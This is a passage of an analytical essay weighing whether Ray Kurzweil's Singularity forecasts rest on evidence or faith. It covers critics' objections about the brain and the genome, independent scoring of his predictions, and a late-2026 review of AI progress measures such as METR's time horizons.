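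AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the data to test whether older people predicted shorter waits for AI, as they should if they want it to arrive in time to save them. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts also noted that the main weakness of both tests is that they asked about human-level AI, which wouldn't in itself save anyone from death. Uploading or the Singularity might, so the law could still hold for predictions about those. Maes's lost data remain the strongest evidence that it does.

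### What a motive can prove

Even if the wish to escape death influenced Kurzweil's dates, concluding that they are wrong for that reason would be the genetic fallacy. The motive would still matter wherever readers have to take his word for something. Armstrong and Sotala write that his 1999 forecast combines several methods, and that his own expertise is the main evidence for the law behind it. They add that experts judge worst when they get no feedback, and nobody who predicts the first human-level machine gets any until it arrives. Hope can bias that kind of judgement more easily than a measurement of chip prices, so it is sensible to check the claims that the wish would affect most.

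Zimmer did this with *Transcend*, a health guide by Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman. The book recommends 500 milligrams of vitamin C a day and says the vitamin has value in preventing and treating cancer. It cites a small study of precancerous cells in culture dishes as evidence. Zimmer contrasts this with a decade-long trial of 7,627 women, which found that the same dose had no overall benefit in preventing cancer. Wishful thinking would produce this kind of mistake, but health writers who don't expect to live for ever make it too.

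Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, does much better on the same kind of check. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2031. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of human-level AI by 2047. The Metaculus forecasters aren't all Kurzweil's age, so his lifespan can't explain why their date is so close to his.

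Believers also argue from motive, and their arguments are no better than the charge they answer. In *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil says his ideas make people feel "threatened" and that those who claim to have accepted death are fooling themselves. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, told Lyons that academics scoff because the Singularity would disrupt the established order.

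Aaronson was more candid about this than most people on either side, writing that his perceptions were "as colored by my emotions and life experiences as Kurzweil's are by his". Where Kurzweil saw steady progress, he saw a few fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed. He thought they both had a duty to give reasons "open to refutation and revision", and he gave several. One was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that came first. He also saw no support in the history of science for the idea that a field must either be failing or be on track to reach its goal within our lifetimes.

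Aaronson said that, if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI many centuries or millennia away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build it with knowledge that it was far off. Although Aaronson had admitted his bias in advance, his guess was much further from the forecasts of 2025 than Kurzweil's.

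## Do Kurzweil's trends make the forecast science rather than faith?

In 2011 Kurzweil told the New York Times by email that any comparison between the Singularity and religion was "incorrect", because his thesis was based on a detailed scientific analysis of the history of technology "and not on ...". The article, *The Promise of Rapture for the High-Tech Elite*, also quoted Kevin Kelly, who had discussed the idea with Kurzweil at length. Kelly said that Kurzweil had no doubt and "an answer for every objection", and he replied "Exactly" when the reporter asked whether this was faith in the traditional sense.

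Kelly was describing Kurzweil's manner. Someone with an answer to every objection may be a believer or may have good answers, and the only way to tell is to examine the answers.

### A chain of S-curves

The analysis Kurzweil meant is the law of accelerating returns. A new technology usually improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as it nears its limits, tracing an S-shaped curve. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) described computing as a series of these curves. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and keep the vacuum inside, they turned to transistors. He counted five technologies in a century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each one levelled off or will, but the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing exponentially, because engineers search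 harder for a successor as a technology nears its limits.

Moore's law, which says that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth of Kurzweil's curves, so its end wouldn't refute him. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) traced the growth in computing back to the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. In his account, feedback makes this growth "doubly exponential", so the doubling time itself gets shorter.

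Kurzweil doesn't accept every extrapolation. When Kelly cited a blogger's extension of one of his charts, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called it "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis was logarithmic. He added that even with a suitable chart, one has to make sure that there are technologies to continue the trend and that they won't level off too soon. That takes judgement, since five successions in a row are decent evidence for a sixth but don't guarantee it.

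Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier thought any calculator of 1901 was better value than a machine of 2001. The question about 1901 proves little, because slow, steady improvement would also have made the later machine better value. The point about adding data is stronger, since anyone can check it by looking up more prices. It is weaker for Kurzweil's charts of milestones in evolution and technology, because whoever draws the chart decides what counts as a milestone.

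Nordmann doubted that progress had accelerated. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and computers, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. He thought the inventions of his own lifetime had mattered much less. He also argued that Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up, so its success was no reason to expect exponential progress in medicine or the study of the mind.

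Kurzweil can reply that the law covers only information technologies. In 2001 he conceded that transport had levelled off at the top of its S-curve, and in 2010 he complained about people who pointed to razors with ever more blades and asked where the eight-bladed ones were. This reply answers Nordmann's example of his grandmother, but it also means we can't use the law to predict longer lives unless medicine is an information technology. Kurzweil says it has just become one, because biologists can read the genome and test treatments on simulators. We might then be able to use the law to predict how cheap genetic data will be, but not how much longer the data will help anyone to live.

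### Horgan's argument from the brain

Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that fast hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. He estimated in 2001 that the price-performance of processors doubled every year, while the productivity of programmers doubled about every six years. Over thirty years, price-performance would grow a billionfold and programmers would become 32 times as productive. Kurzweil's main plan for closing the gap was to work out how the brain works and copy its methods. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to match a brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030.

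John Horgan's article attacked that plan. He started from the arithmetic that believers use. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each handles ten signals a second, it performs 10^15 × 10 = 10^16 operations a second. Kurzweil had estimated between 10^14 and 10^16 from working models of brain regions, and he used the highest number to be safe. When Horgan updated the article for Scientific American, some supercomputers had already passed 10^16 operations a second.

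Horgan argued that they lacked the neural code. The oldest proposal, from the 1930s, is a rate code, in which only the number of signals per second matters. The sequences 010101 and 100011 would then mean the same thing, because each contains three signals. Under a temporal code, the timing matters too, so they can mean different things. Other proposals involve large groups of cells firing together. Christof Koch told Horgan that there may be no universal principle and that brains may invent new codes as they need them. Until someone can read the signals, engineers with faster computers still won't know what to copy when they upload a mind, or what a brain implant should write into one.

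Horgan also used a thought experiment by the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus. The recording wouldn't reveal what he feels, because that depends on his whole history, including a childhood incident in which a bus almost ran him over. Horgan concluded that a mind isn't simple enough to extract and move.

The brain may not have to be simple for us to copy it, since a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. But the scribe has to know which marks are writing and which are stains, and neuroscientists don't yet know which physical details of the brain matter. Rose suspects that genes and hormones process information too, not just nerve signals.

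If he is right and the brain does 1,000 times more computation than Kurzweil assumed, computing power that doubles every year would make up the difference in ten years, because 2^10 = 1,024. A forecast for 2029 would become one for 2039. At the pace Nordmann gives for Moore's law, a doubling every 18 to 24 months, the delay would be 15 to 20 years. With exponential growth, then, even a huge error about hardware causes a fairly short delay. Nobody can calculate the delay from an error about understanding in the same way, because nobody knows how many doublings would make up for not understanding the neural code. The biologist PZ Myers made this complaint in a dispute with Kurzweil two years after Horgan's article. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) wrote that Kurzweil had no measure of how much we know about the brain, how much we need to know, or how fast we are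 learning it.

Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that the problem may also get harder as the tools get better. If each gain of one per cent takes ten times as much computing as the one before, doubling computing power every year produces one such gain every 3.3 years, so exponential growth in the tools yields only linear progress. The blog's example was speech recognition, whose accuracy seemed to have stalled. Neural networks soon overcame that obstacle, so apparent diminishing returns can be temporary, but nobody could have predicted the date of the breakthrough from chip prices.

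### Fifty million bytes of genome

Kurzweil responded to the special report in 2008 by saying that the critics in it obviously hadn't read *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a long chapter answering objections like theirs. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he said much the same about Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had challenged the forecast in an essay with his colleague Mark Greaves. The complaint is fair if the critics repeated objections he had already discussed, but his answers might still be wrong.

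Kurzweil's main answer in 2008 was that the brain is much simpler than it looks. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes of data, but much of it is repetition, so it compresses to about 50 million. He argued that because the genome contains the brain's design, the design can't be more complex than that, and that engineers can handle 50 million bytes. His example was the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement, which repeats one basic pattern of cells billions of times with some random variation.

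Myers attacked the premise in a post that Gizmodo carried. He said the genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, not the brain's design, and that the brain takes shape as cells interact. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He claimed only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Skepticblog replied that no brain exists before that interaction, because the visual cortex needs sight to develop and the language areas need speech. Myers compared the argument to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software it runs must be simple.

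The two sides agreed more than they seemed to. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that the connections in a human brain hold about a million times more information than the genome, and that the rest comes from randomness and experience. His figure may limit how much a builder has to specify at the start, if the builder also has a substitute for the chemistry of living cells. But we can't infer from it how long people will take to discover that specification. A short program can be very hard to work out, and biologists have sequenced the genome but still can't explain how it produces a mind.

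The genome argument also supports human-level AI better than it supports uploading. A machine that learns may need only a short design and a lot of experience. Today's language models are roughly like this, with compact training programs and enormous amounts of data. But uploading Kurzweil would require the connections that make his brain different from everyone else's, and the genome doesn't specify those. Myers made the same point when he said that a uniform array of identical modules couldn't reproduce Kurzweil's brain.

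### Scoring the predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* included many predictions for 2009, so people could check Kurzweil's method once that year ended. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 and that 89 were "entirely correct". He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October he had divided the same book's predictions into 147 and rated 115 entirely correct.

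John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, examined this scoring in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. He thought loopholes made many of the predictions almost impossible to prove wrong. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If he meant that they would become small enough to carry everywhere, Rennie wrote, that had already happened, because his audience probably had smartphones in their pockets. Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and insisted that they were. Rennie cited a market survey that expected them to reach only about 6 per cent of the market outside memory chips by 2015. Kurzweil's longer review gives a similar forecast for one type of 3-D chip, but still counts the prediction as true.

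Stuart Armstrong, whose test of forecasters' lifespans appears in the previous section, wanted people other than Kurzweil to judge Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, did the same. In a later exercise, 34 people rated 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019.

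| Judge | Year predicted | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 65% |

Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Whether he was acceptable is hard to test, because nobody knows how another well-informed person would have scored in 1999. The score also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a wrong prediction about roads counted as half right.

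The second half of the verdict bears more directly on the charge of faith. A forecaster who counts his misses as hits can't learn from them, and in his own review, Kurzweil found almost no fault with his method. On the other hand, he has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass as human by 2029, his most important date, and he can't judge the result himself.

A reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, while his predictions about software were generally much better. If that is right, his record supports his forecast for AI more than his forecast for ageing.

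### Is belief without proof faith?

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his co-author Alexander Bringsjord argue that people who believe in the Singularity do so on faith. They allow three possible grounds for believing in something momentous that nobody has yet seen. A rationalist needs a proof or a strong argument, an empiricist needs to perceive the thing directly, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords reject the abstract arguments for the Singularity, and they say that observation counts against it, because any sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of machines that try to use language.

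The classification is too strict. Nobody can directly perceive an event that hasn't happened, so someone who predicts next year's harvest from past harvests would also have to produce a strong argument or count as a fideist. Most forecasts rest on evidence that falls short of proof, so it is more useful to ask how strong the evidence is. The toddler example was real evidence against the forecast, but language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and by the Bringsjords' own reasoning this should count in its favour.

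### Where the forecasts stand in December 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

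Some evidence supports the feedback at the centre of Kurzweil's law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

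Progress is less impressive on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up when models that reason step by step appeared in 2024, but warned that the change may be confined to fields like programming and mathematics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Machines therefore don't yet match people in every field, but Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, now three years away, no longer looks eccentric.

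All this happened without anyone deciphering the neural code, which counts heavily against sceptics who thought machine intelligence would have to wait for an understanding of the brain. But in 2006 Kurzweil himself expected scientists to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years", and they haven't. His trend has held up better than his plan for reaching human-level AI, though he had rightly said in 2001 that understanding the brain wasn't the only route.

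Uploading a mind requires understanding the brain. In 2008, experts quoted in the special report thought that scientists would be lucky to figure out a fruit fly's brain in 20 years. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 nerve cells. But a wiring diagram doesn't record everything the cells do, and a human brain has more than half a million times as many cells, so Horgan's objection to uploading still stands.

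Nordmann's objection to merging with machines needs more qualification. He had mocked the idea that brain-computer links, which carried 40 bits a minute in 2006, would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed woman could produce 62 words a minute, just over a third of the speed of ordinary conversation, through implants that decoded her attempts to speak. Researchers can evidently use some brain signals without a general theory of the neural code. But decoding the movements of speech is far easier than adding knowledge or intelligence to a brain, which is what Kurzweil expects the links to do in the 2030s.

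The forecast for ageing has the worst record. In his 2001 essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would add more than a year annually within ten years. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years. He now expects to reach that threshold, called longevity escape velocity, in about 2032, so the date has slipped by about 21 years in the 25 years since the essay. Genetic data did become much cheaper, as he predicted, but Nordmann had warned that doctors already had more measurements than they could use.
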